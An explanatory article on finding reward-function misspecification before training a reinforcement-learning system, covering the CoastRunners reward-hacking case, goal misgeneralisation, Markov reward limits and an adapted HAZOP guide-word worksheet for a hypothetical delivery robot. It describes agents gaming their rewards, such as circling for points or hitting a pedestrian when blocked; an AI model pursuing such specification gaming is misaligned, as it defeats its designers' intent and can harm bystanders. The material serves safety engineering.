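# Listing the ways a reward or cost function can misdescribe intended behaviour before an AI system is trained

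## What a reward specification is and how it can fail

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Engineers use it to train robots, driving software and game-playing programs, and developers of large language models use it to shape how their models answer. Somebody has to decide beforehand what earns reward, and that decision can miss what the person wanted, sometimes in ways that look obvious once a trained system has exploited them. Safety engineers have long had methods for listing, from a design on paper, how it could go wrong. Developers can use these methods, along with direct calculation, to look for mistakes in the reward before training.

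### Policies, returns and the objective

At each moment the environment is in some state: for a driving system, where the car is, how fast it moves and what stands in front of it. The system chooses an action, the state changes, and a reward follows. The rule that picks an action in each state is the policy, written π. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a trajectory. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

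$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. A large bonus for reaching a distant destination may therefore add very little to the return calculated at the start of the journey.

Chance plays a part in most environments, and one policy therefore produces different trajectories on different runs. Training aims at the average. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, give the usual objective, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

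$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi\right]$$

They add that the reward function implicitly defines every objective, including safety. If frightening a cyclist does not change that sum, the objective does not distinguish drives that frighten cyclists from drives that do not.

Researchers in some fields speak of a cost function instead. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, treat cost, loss and reward functions as roughly equivalent, except that designers maximise a reward and minimise the others. "Cost" can also mean a separate quantity that must stay under a limit while training increases the reward. Senczyszyn and colleagues point out that such constrained training needs safety limits defined in advance. Designers therefore still have to describe what they want.

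A reward specification here means everything that determines what training rewards. It includes the reward or cost function, or the preference data or automatic grader that replaces it, along with the discount, the time step and the rules for ending an episode. The ending rules can reverse an incentive. For example, a car might get 10 points for arriving, which ends the episode. If it also gets a bonus of 1 point for every second on the road, it scores highest by delaying its arrival for as long as it can. If every episode lasted the same number of seconds whatever the car did, the bonus would not change which behaviour scores highest.

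### When the ranking comes out wrong

The objective compares policies only by expected return. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because only the ranking matters. A specification failure occurs when the specification ranks behaviours differently from the intent, so that behaviour B gets a higher return than behaviour A even though the designers and the people affected would prefer A. "Intent" means what these people want, whether or not anyone has written it down.

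Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) apply nearly the same test in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the problem in language models. They write r* for the true, unobserved objective and r̃ for the proxy reward used in training, and they call the reward misspecified whenever r̃ fails to preserve the preference ordering of r*. They also define a "proxy gap", r* − r̃, but a large gap does not by itself show that the reward is misspecified. For example, a proxy equal to half the true value differs from it almost everywhere but still ranks all answers in the right order.

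A reward function can rank single trajectories correctly and still rank policies wrongly, because a policy's average score depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose a designer gives 10 points for a prompt arrival, 5 for a late one and 4 for a collision, which is the intended order. A cautious policy that always arrives late earns 5. A reckless policy that arrives promptly half the time and collides the other half earns 7 on average, so it ranks higher. A reviewer who checked only that collisions score lowest would miss this.

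Every reward function leaves out most of the world, so an omission alone doesn't show that the function is flawed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, states that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. An omission matters when the system could do something worse than the intended behaviour and still score at least as well. Equal scores can be enough, because the reward then does nothing to steer training away from the worse behaviour.

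OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known failure of ranking. The company was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

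The boat is meant to finish the course, but it scores more by circling the lagoon. If each circuit takes *c* seconds and hits three targets worth *p* points each, circling for *H* seconds earns about 3*pH*/*c* points. That total grows for as long as the episode lasts, while the targets on a single run of the course are worth a fixed number of points. Someone who knew where the targets were and how quickly they reappeared could have worked this out by hand before training.

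Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well under the specification but badly against the intent. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI company DeepMind, use "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Most of OpenAI's proposed remedies avoided having the designer write the reward: imitate human demonstrations, collect human judgements of whole episodes, or infer a common-sense reward from many similar games. A learned reward is still a specification, so it can also misrank behaviour. In OpenAI's example of a faulty inferred reward, an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little when the stakes are higher.

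### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

A trained system can misbehave for reasons other than its reward. In 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind introduced three useful terms for discussing this, in the first post on the blog announced in *New DeepMind AI safety research blog*. The ideal specification is a hypothetical complete description of what the designer wants. The design specification is the one the designer builds into the system. The revealed specification is the one an observer would infer from what the system does.

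Rudner and Toner illustrate the ideal, design and revealed specifications with a robot that moves a mug. Ideally, the robot moves the mug from one place to another within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification might be a formula that encourages the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position. The revealed specification is what the robot does in the real world. The formula doesn't penalise breaking the mug, so a robot that slams the mug down in the right place on time would score well.

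Like the boat race, that would be a wrong specification, a gap between ideal and design. But the code that implements a design can also compute something other than what the designer chose. Gu (2024), in *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, gives an example involving a rule against collisions. The rule is correct, but the software rounds its numbers and reads the sensors only at intervals, so it can miss the moments when two vehicles touch. Gu deliberately made the rounding coarser and the intervals longer. In simulation, the vehicle then came closer to an obstacle than the chosen safety threshold, although it was following a strategy meant to rule out collisions. This did not happen in 100 simulated runs with adequate settings. Only the rounding is clearly an implementation fault, because the definition above counts the time step between readings as part of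 the specification.

Even when the design and the code are both right, a system can learn an unintended goal and pursue it in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In the game CoinRun, an agent got 10 points for reaching a coin that was usually at the right-hand end of the level. When the designers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right and skipped it. The reward correctly gave a higher score for getting the coin than for missing it, but when the coin was at the right-hand end, going right earned the same score as getting the coin.

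These failures get mixed up in the literature. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among concepts "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking. This grouping is unhelpful for anyone planning a review, because the repairs differ. A better reward would have fixed the boat's behaviour, whereas the obvious repair for CoinRun is to vary the coin's position in the training levels and leave the reward function alone. *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation*, a forum post that a newcomer to the field wrote as a course project, argues against assigning each failure to a single category. In a hide-and-seek game, for example, the hiding team won by exploiting a glitch to throw a ramp out of the playing area, and one can fault the reward, the simulated physics or both. The post carries little authority, but its objection is fair, because the labels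 name gaps and one accident can involve several of them.

Before training, comparing the reward function with the intended behaviour can expose a wrong specification. Finding an implementation fault also requires checking the code. Goal misgeneralisation depends on the training situations and the learning process, so someone who reads only the reward function is unlikely to predict it. Conversely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a learned policy need not maximise its training criterion, so a high-scoring bad behaviour on a reviewer's list may not appear in the trained system.

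### Why look before training

Training the system and watching for failures is an alternative that works well for crude ones. Rudner and Toner observe that the simplest failures, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug in the simulator, usually become obvious long before deployment. They worry more about failures that tests miss and that appear only over long periods or at large scale. Recommendation systems that maximise user engagement have learned to serve disinformation and extremist content to the users who find it engaging. Amazon built a tool that rated résumés by their similarity to those of people it had already hired, and engineers discovered only after several months that it marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In both cases, someone with only the written objective could have asked what else would score highly. Rudner and Toner similarly recommend that policymakers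 ask what objective a system has and what perverse behaviour optimising it could encourage.

Watching a trained system also makes it hard to tell the causes of a failure apart. A car that hits a cyclist in a test may have a bad reward, a bug or a badly generalised goal, and the collision looks the same in each case. Reviewing the specification before training examines the reward on its own, when changing it means editing a few lines. A review can also save computation by showing that a task can't be done safely, in which case there is no point in training. Gu ran two automatic checks on a driving scenario, one for whether any safe route existed and one for whether a safe route reached the destination, and together they took under three seconds on a laptop.

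Safety engineering offers three established methods for this sort of review. In HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team applies fixed guide words such as NO, MORE or REVERSE to each part of a design to find deviations from its intent. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) dates the method to the 1970s. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts treat accidents as failures of control and examine how each control action could become unsafe. FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) is a table of how each part can fail, the effect of each failure and its priority. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) trace it back to the 1940s in *From Silos to Systems*.

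### How developed the field is

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) examined the rewards that researchers had proposed for self-driving cars. Most of these add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The sum can favour driving into an obstacle that blocks the road, because the penalty for waiting eventually exceeds the penalty for crashing. The reviewers looked for a comprehensive framework for validating reward functions and found none. The one exception they name is a manual procedure of eight sanity checks. They doubt that people can carry it out in a domain as complex as driving, since one of the checks is whether the reward unintentionally encourages undesired behaviour.

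Later work has partly closed this gap. Gu cites the review and proposes a "reward automaton", a small state machine that fixes which reward terms rise or fall in each situation. A model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach, then tests the automaton together with a model of the vehicle. One example property is that the weighted sum of the safety, comfort and progress rewards never exceeds zero in an unsafe situation. If the checker finds a violation, it produces a concrete counterexample before training starts. However, the method covers only driving, requires a formal model of the car and its surroundings, and tests only properties that somebody has already thought of. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a workflow that turns a task description into a set of reward terms and uses preference questions to narrow down their weights.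 It helps designers build a reward but does not give them a way to search an existing one for faults.

Rismani and colleagues also applied STPA to three AI systems, including an insulin-dosing system under development that uses reinforcement learning, and analysed both the development process and the product. Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA to a delivery drone, but their procedure starts with an already trained agent. They use the hazards they find to revise the reward, so the first version is not examined before training.

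Guide words are less established in machine learning. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes the existing set as "unproven for use in ML applications" and leaves open whether machine learning needs new ones. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an exercise in which decision-makers use an adapted set (No, Partial, Wrong Level, Deferred, Assumed, As-If) and have 90 minutes, without automated help, to find objections that a safety analysis has not yet recorded. The exercise examines the case for a system's safety, not its reward. Three searches of the preprint literature up to October 2026 found no study that applies guide words directly to a reward function. The searches did not cover the general web or news, so examples may exist elsewhere, such as in industrial practice. Until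 a published trial tests how well the method works, applying guide words to a reward rests on an analogy with their use in the process industries.

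## Writing the specification out so that it can be examined

Every method for reviewing a reward compares the specification with the intent, so a team first has to write both down side by side. The specification is often spread across code, configuration files and the default settings of a training library, and the intent may be only one sentence in a project plan. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, had to write to the researchers behind most of the papers they studied closely to recover missing parts of the specification. They suggest that writing out the full problem may itself reveal mistakes.

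### The intent

A usable statement of intent covers the outcomes wanted, the outcomes to avoid, the people affected, the risk they would accept and the conditions in which the system will operate. Task descriptions tend to mix these ends with means. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* suggests separating them by listing every objective, asking why each one matters, and repeating this until the answers cover the task. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways of saving time, so the statement only needs to include saving time.

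The people affected by a self-driving car include passengers, manufacturers, regulators, and nearby cyclists, pedestrians and residents. Knox and colleagues note that the weight each group deserves may differ between regions, so the same car might need several reward functions. The specification must state the acceptable risk as a number or a comparison. Only a parked car is certain to cause no collisions, so the designers need to decide how many cancelled trips they would accept to prevent one crash. Human drivers seem to make a similar judgement when they refuse to drive in severe weather.

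Turning an outcome into a measurement can change its meaning. Knox and colleagues tried defining progress as the fraction of the route a car has covered. By that measure, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. The framework pairs the objective of minimising collisions with a measurement of peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). Hard braking that prevents a crash would score badly on that measure. Writing the outcome first and the measurement next to it helps a reader see that one has been substituted for the other.

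### The specification

For each reward term, the designers record what triggers it, its unit, its weight and how the software measures it. They also record the discount factor, the time step, the starting conditions and the rules for ending an episode, because these settings can change which behaviour scores highest.

Knox and colleagues describe a driving system that applied a discount factor of 0.99 every 0.4 seconds. At that rate, a reward one minute away keeps about 22% of its value. If the same factor were applied every 0.1 seconds, the reward would keep about 0.2%. The discount factor therefore means little without the time step. The starting conditions also matter because the expected return is an average over them, so a danger that rarely arises from them has little effect on the score.

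The specification should state how training treats a time limit, as well as how long the limit is. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the limits they found exist only to make training feasible and are not part of the task. The training algorithm can treat the cut-off as a real ending, so that nothing afterwards counts, or it can estimate the rewards that would have followed. These choices can favour different behaviour, even if the specification gives the limit as "600 seconds" in both cases.

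### A delivery robot written out

A hypothetical delivery robot moves at 1 metre per second on a 100-metre route. It gets +10 on delivery, +0.1 for each metre it moves towards the goal, −0.01 per second and −5 for hitting a person. There is no penalty for moving away from the goal. The designers do not discount rewards, and the episode ends on delivery, on a collision or after 600 seconds. They want prompt delivery without harm.

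| Intended outcome | Term that stands for it |
|---|---|
| The parcel reaches the customer | +10 on delivery, which also ends the episode |
| Delivery is prompt | −0.01 per second |
| The robot hits nobody | −5 for hitting a person, which also ends the episode |
| The robot does not frighten people or block their way | |
| The parcel arrives undamaged | |
| The robot damages no property and hurts no animals | |
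| The robot stops or turns back when going on would be dangerous | |
| | +0.1 per metre moved towards the goal, with no deduction for moving away |

The rows with an empty right-hand cell come from asking what "harm" could include. An omission like this matters only if the robot could behave worse without lowering its score. For example, it could push through the queue at a bus stop when an equally long route would avoid it. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, call a specification underspecified when an optimal solution can produce behaviour other than the target. In their user study, people without AI expertise specified and interpreted simple reward functions about as well as goals, although they strongly preferred goals. People affected by a system may therefore be able to help check a table like this one, at least for small tasks.

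The cell on the left is empty because the progress term is a shaping reward. Nobody wants the metres for their own sake, but rewarding them gives the robot some feedback before its first successful delivery. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, recommends first writing a reward without such terms and then adding any shaping separately. He also recommends rewards whose total a person can put into words. For example, if a robot gets −1 per step until it reaches the goal, its total reward is minus the time taken. The delivery robot's progress term adds up to a tenth of all the metres it moves towards the goal, which is more than a tenth of the net distance gained if the robot moves back and covers some metres again.

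On the intended trip, the robot takes 100 seconds and earns 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. The designers have not specified the time step, how crowded the route is, or how the software recognises a delivery or a collision with a person. These omissions can lead to errors. If a programmer enters −0.01 per step instead of per second, and the software takes ten steps a second, the time penalty for the intended trip rises from 1 to 10.

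### Dividing the specification into nodes

HAZOP teams divide a design into parts called nodes and examine each one. There is no established procedure for dividing a reward specification this way. A team could do it by reward term, outcome, phase of the task or data flow, and each choice makes something easy to miss.

If each reward term is a node, the robot has four nodes and the team can question every number closely. But the frightened pedestrian has no node, because no term refers to her. The team may also overlook how terms interact. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, which counts the same damage twice.

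If each intended outcome is a node, missing terms are immediately visible. But the progress term, which is a shaping reward, has no node because it matches no intended outcome. This is a serious gap because a system that strongly optimises a shaping reward can do worse on the outcomes people care about.

Dividing by phase gives nodes for setting off, travelling, handing over the parcel and ending the episode. This draws attention to the ending rules and to places such as the doorstep, where the robot comes close to people. But the discount and the time limit act across all phases, and so do trade-offs between reward collected on the way and reward for arriving.

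A team can also look for measurement faults by following the data from the sensors, through the calculation of each term, to the total that the training algorithm receives. For instance, if the robot's position estimate jitters while it stands still, the software may record many small movements towards the goal and reward each one, without deducting anything for the movements back. This approach can miss cases where every signal is accurate but measures the wrong thing.

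For a specification as small as the robot's, going through it once by term and once by outcome is a sensible minimum and covers the empty cells in both columns. The discount, time step, starting conditions and ending rules need their own node because they don't belong to any single term.

### What a reward on single steps cannot express

Sometimes no entry in the right-hand column can capture the intended behaviour. Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether such rewards can express every task. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks in certain environments.

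In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. In another, an agent should choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. To see why this fails, imagine a robot that passes two junctions, turns left or right at each, and reaches the second junction whatever it did at the first. It should turn left once and right once, in either order. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ those at the second. The acceptable routes earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂, and the unacceptable ones earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. But

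$$(L_1 + R_2) + (R_1 + L_2) = (L_1 + L_2) + (R_1 + R_2)$$

If every acceptable route earned more than every unacceptable one, the left side would be larger than the right, but no choice of the four numbers makes it larger.

The problem disappears if the state at the second junction includes a record of the first turn. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) clarifies that the limits concern rewards that are Markov in the same state space the designer uses to express the preferences. Some of the impossible tasks are also harmless, since they require a preference between policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. In practice, reviewers can check whether the value of a step depends on an earlier event that the state does not record. For example, designers may want a delivery robot to ring the doorbell once but not ten times. If the state includes no count of earlier rings,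 every ring earns the same reward, and the designers can only encourage all of them or discourage all of them.

Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Designers don't choose tasks at random, so this is weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. The paper includes an algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it works only if the environment is finite and the designer knows exactly how it behaves. Abel and colleagues also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which matters when operating conditions vary.

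Using several reward signals together removes part of the limit. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of signals can characterise any set of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in a given state), but does not include an algorithm for checking the conditions in a particular case. Designers can also use temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "always", "eventually" and "only after".

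### When designers picture the system wrongly

A reward can also fail because its designers are mistaken about what the system can do or how its environment works. Mechergui and Sreedharan, in *Expectation Alignment* (2024), describe a designer's expectations as limits on how often the system visits certain states. For example, it should never visit a forbidden state and should visit a goal state at least sometimes. They call a reward "human-sufficient" if every policy the designer thinks could result would meet all the expectations in the world as the designer pictures it. Such a reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the system's actual environment breaks an expectation.

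In the paper's example, one switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer has them the wrong way round. Any reward that makes pressing the "safe" switch optimal in the designer's model of the system sends the real system to the unsafe state. The paper concludes that sometimes no reward fits both the designer's model and the real system, so a search for the designer's one "true" reward cannot succeed.

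This conclusion seems to depend on what the designer can reward. In the formal setup, each reward is assigned to a state and an action, and the agent takes no action in the end states, so the designer can reward only the press of a switch. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work whichever way the switches are wired. That is a good reason to reward outcomes instead of actions, but designers may still leave out a penalty for something they believe impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table.

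Mechergui and Sreedharan also built an algorithm that uses the written reward to work out which states the designer might want the system to reach or avoid. When it cannot satisfy all these possible expectations, it asks questions such as "do I need to avoid this state?" They tested it on five kinds of grid world, in which the designer's map differed slightly from the real one. It needed between 1.4 and about 14 questions on average, depending on the grid, and took less than five minutes. A simplified version of an earlier method, which asks no questions, produced policies that broke about one to six expectations on average. However, the researchers took the answers from the known correct solution instead of asking people, and they gave the algorithm the designer's mistaken map in advance. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method would work with real designers, because no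 record of their mistakes would be available to the algorithm.

A team can still use the idea without the algorithm by listing its beliefs about the system alongside the statement of intent. The delivery robot's designers might write that they believe it stays on the pavement, keeps moving forward, and registers a delivery only when a customer takes the parcel. An engineer who knows the robot can then check each belief.

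### Keeping the document current

The written specification goes out of date as soon as somebody changes a weight, a sensor or the place of use. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues propose a document that designers revise throughout a system's life. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), proposed preparing such reports beforehand and modelling them on the "model cards" and "datasheets" that developers write for trained models and data sets.

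A Reward Report has six sections: system details, optimisation intent, institutional interface, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Under optimisation intent, the designers describe the goal, the metrics in the reward and any known cases of reward hacking in the same field. They also list "oversight metrics", which they will monitor, and explain why they left these out of the reward. Some of the robot's empty cells could go here. Its designers might, for instance, count complaints from pedestrians without including them in the reward. The institutional interface section covers the people affected and how they can contest a decision. Under implementation, the designers explain how they scaled the reward terms, how they measure each one and when those measurements are valid.

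The form does not replace the two-column table, since it has no separate entries for the discount, the time step or the ending rules, and a team would need to add them. Gilbert and colleagues demonstrate the form on several systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, where filling it in raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would make the company take the chatbot offline. They do not test whether filling in a report helps designers find faults they would otherwise miss.

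The maintenance section sets a date for the next review and lists events that should trigger an earlier one, such as a safety metric crossing a threshold. It also contains a changelog where the designers record each update and the reason for it. If the robot's designers raised the collision penalty or moved the robot to a busier street, a reviewer could use the changelog to find which nodes to examine again.

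## Going through the specification with guide words

After writing out its specification and its intent, a team still has to look for mismatches between them. It can use HAZOP's guide words, but the method needs one change for a reward function. In an ordinary HAZOP, the team assumes the design is correct and looks for ways the system could depart from it, whereas a reward function can be wrong as designed.

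### How a HAZOP study works

*Risk Assessment*, a set of university lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, traces HAZOP to work at the chemical company ICI in 1963. ICI and an industry association published the first guide in 1977. Engineers developed the method for plants in which fluids flow through pipes and vessels, and later extended it to software, operating procedures and emergency plans. The current international standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

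A study needs a leader, a recorder and specialists from several disciplines. The leader plans and chairs the meetings and keeps the discussion moving. Haugen and Rausand want the leader to be independent, with no responsibility for the process under study. For a chemical plant, the specialists might include a process engineer, an electrical engineer and a safety engineer. Sessions should last no more than two hours.

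The team first divides the system into nodes and describes the design intent of each. One node might be a pipe that should carry cooling water to a reactor at a set rate. The team picks a parameter of that node, such as flow, and applies a guide word to it. Applying NO to flow gives the deviation "no flow". The team then looks for causes, such as a blockage or a burst pipe, and for consequences, such as an overheating reactor. It notes any safeguard already in place, perhaps a temperature alarm, recommends an action, and names the person responsible for it. The recorder enters all this as one row of a worksheet, and the team moves on to the next guide word.

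IEC lists seven basic guide words and four more for time and order. Most of the examples below come from Haugen and Rausand's slides.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Complete negation of the design intent | No flow when the plant should be producing |
| MORE | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature than the design allows |
| LESS | Quantitative decrease | Lower pressure than normal |
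| AS WELL AS | Something additional happens | Other valves close at the same time |
| PART OF | Only some of the intent happens | Only part of the system shuts down |
| REVERSE | Logical opposite of the intent | Liquid flows backwards during a shutdown |
| OTHER THAN | Complete substitution | Liquid enters the gas pipes |
| EARLY, LATE | Wrong clock time | A valve opens an hour too soon |
| BEFORE, AFTER | Wrong order | Heating starts before the vessel is full |

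A team may add its own guide words if it settles on them before the examination starts. The guide words and parameters form a grid, and IEC expects some cells to stay empty because not every combination describes a credible event. The leader usually picks the useful combinations in advance. The team can apply all the guide words to one parameter at a time, or apply one guide word at a time to all the parameters. In principle, both orders should give the same results.

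### Changing the baseline

According to IEC, the design intent is the baseline for the examination. The study doesn't verify it, but the leader should make sure beforehand that it is accurate. This is reasonable for a cooling pipe, because engineers generally know what flow they want, but it doesn't work for a reward function. The delivery robot can collect progress points by driving back and forth while following its specification exactly, so a team that took the specification as its baseline would find no deviation.

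The team therefore has to apply each guide word to the relation between a reward term and the outcome it stands for. It should also apply each word to the signal that the training algorithm receives, because sensors and code can fail to implement a sound design correctly. This second step is an ordinary HAZOP with the specification as the baseline. The team should keep the two sets of results separate because the problems they reveal need different repairs.

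The questions below are an original adaptation of IEC's definitions, and they have not been through a published trial.

| Guide word | Question about the term and its outcome | Question about the signal |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Can the robot earn the reward when the outcome does not happen at all? | Can the software miss the event? |
| MORE | Does the reward stay the same when there is more of the outcome? | Can the amount or the count be too high? |
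| LESS | Does the reward stay the same when there is less of the outcome? | Can the amount or the count be too low? |
| AS WELL AS | Does the term also reward or punish something else? | Can another event set off the signal? |
| PART OF | Does the term cover only part of the outcome? | Does the software register only some of the events? |
| REVERSE | What does the robot earn for the opposite of the outcome? | Can the sign be wrong? |
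| OTHER THAN | Can something quite different earn the reward? | Does the sensor measure a different quantity? |
| EARLY | Can the term take effect too soon? | Can the signal arrive too soon? |
| LATE | Can the term take effect too late or for too long? | Can the signal arrive too late? |

BEFORE and AFTER are missing because the robot's specification contains no sequence of steps. They would apply to a task in which order matters, such as ringing the doorbell before opening the parcel hatch.

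Some parts of a specification do not represent an outcome. The progress bonus is a shaping reward, and the ending rule only sets when scoring stops. For these parts, the team can use the designers' purpose as the baseline. The progress bonus is meant to reward getting closer to the customer, and the ending rule is meant to stop scoring when the trip is over.

### The delivery robot's worksheet

The robot's specification has five nodes: the delivery bonus (+10), the progress bonus (+0.1 per metre), the time charge (−0.01 per second), the collision penalty (−5 for hitting a person) and the ending rule (delivery, collision or 600 seconds). Applying nine guide words to each node produces 45 prompts, or 90 questions if the team asks about both the outcome and the signal.

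The following worksheet is an invented example, not a record of a real study. It shows 11 of the possible rows. Ten concern the relation between a term and its outcome, and the other is marked "signal". The safeguard column lists any other part of the specification that already works against the behaviour.

| Node and guide word | Deviation | Behaviour that could score well | Existing safeguard | Possible action |
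|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery bonus, NO | Reaching the address counts as delivery, even without a handover | Leaving the parcel on the pavement | None | Pay only when the customer confirms receipt |
| Delivery bonus, PART OF | A broken parcel earns the full 10 points | Rough handling that saves time | None | Deduct points for damage |
| Progress bonus, REVERSE | Moving away from the goal costs nothing | Driving back and forth over the same stretch | Time charge, but it is too small | Deduct 0.1 per metre moved away |
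| Progress bonus, OTHER THAN | The software measures straight-line distance instead of distance along the route | Cutting across a road or a garden | None, unless the robot hits someone | Measure distance along permitted paths |
| Time charge, AS WELL AS | The charge applies to careful waiting as well as to dawdling | Squeezing past people instead of letting them go first | Collision penalty, if contact occurs | Suspend the charge while the robot gives way |
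| Collision penalty, PART OF | Only people count | Hitting dogs, bicycles or parked cars when this is quicker | None | Add penalties or limits for animals and property |
| Collision penalty, MORE | A serious injury costs the same 5 points as a light knock | Failing to brake before an unavoidable impact | None | Make the penalty depend on the force |
| Collision penalty, NO (signal) | The contact sensor misses light touches | Brushing past people | None | Test the sensor with light contacts |
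| Ending rule, EARLY | A crash stops the time charge | Hitting someone when delivery has become impossible | Collision penalty, but it can be smaller than the charge for waiting | Deduct the remaining time charge after a crash |
| Ending rule, LATE | The episode can last 600 seconds although the trip takes 100 | Spending the extra time collecting progress points | Time charge, but it is too small | Repair the progress bonus |
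| Ending rule, PART OF | No ending covers a trip that the robot safely abandons | Pressing on through danger | Collision penalty, if it hits a person | End the episode when the robot returns safely |

The row for REVERSE on the progress bonus shows how a guide word leads to a finding. The bonus is meant to reward movement towards the customer, so the opposite is movement away, and the specification has no entry for that. The team must then ask what a robot could gain from the omission. Going back one metre and forward again takes two seconds, so the robot loses 0.02 points and earns 0.1. Each row needs a similar comparison of returns, because without it the team can only suspect that a deviation is a problem.

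Findings also depend on how the team words the outcome. If the outcome for the collision penalty is "the robot hits nobody", a penalty for hitting people covers all of it, and the team finds no gap when it applies PART OF. But in their original statement of intent, the designers asked for delivery "without harm", and hitting people is only one part of that. With this wording, PART OF leads the team to consider dogs, bicycles and the pedestrian who has to jump aside. Teams should therefore take the outcome from the statement of intent, not from the reward term.

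Applying EARLY to the ending rule reveals little on a clear route, since a robot that crashes forfeits its delivery bonus. The problem appears when the team imagines a blocked pavement. A robot that cannot get through loses 6 points in time charges if it waits from the start until the time limit, but only 5 if it hits someone immediately. IEC observes that most written design intents cover only normal operation, and it asks teams to consider foreseeable abnormal conditions such as extreme weather. Haugen and Rausand similarly want each node examined for start-up, shutdown and emergencies.

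The progress bonus currently hides this fault. A blocked robot with room to move would score better by driving back and forth than by hitting anyone. If the designers deduct points for moving away, driving back and forth no longer raises its score, and hitting someone scores higher than waiting whenever more than 500 seconds remain. Correcting one row can make another more dangerous. The proposed change to the time charge has a similar weakness, because a robot could avoid the charge by staying close to people. IEC allows a team to change the design during a study but requires the completed study to match the final design. For a reward function, this means checking every correction against the guide words again.

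It is still sensible to write down a tentative action and move on. Haugen and Rausand list focusing too much on solutions as a pitfall of HAZOP, and IEC says that developing remedies is not a primary objective of the examination.

Many of the other prompts reveal no problem. REVERSE has no credible meaning for the relation between the time charge and promptness, although for the signal it suggests a missing minus sign that would reward the robot for delay. EARLY on the time charge could mean that the clock starts while staff are loading the parcel. If loading takes equally long on every trip, this lowers all returns by the same amount without changing their ranking. Other prompts reveal the same problem twice, as when LATE on the ending rule and REVERSE on the progress bonus both lead to driving back and forth. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* reports the same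 redundancy and treats it as harmless, since the purpose is to find the hazards, whichever word reveals them.

### Choosing words for robots and learning systems

Someone still has to choose the guide words and define them for each new field. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* acknowledges that there is no systematic way to do this, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever does it. Several groups have adapted HAZOP to robots, computer vision and machine learning. None of the four adaptations described here examines a reward function, but parts of them can be applied to one.

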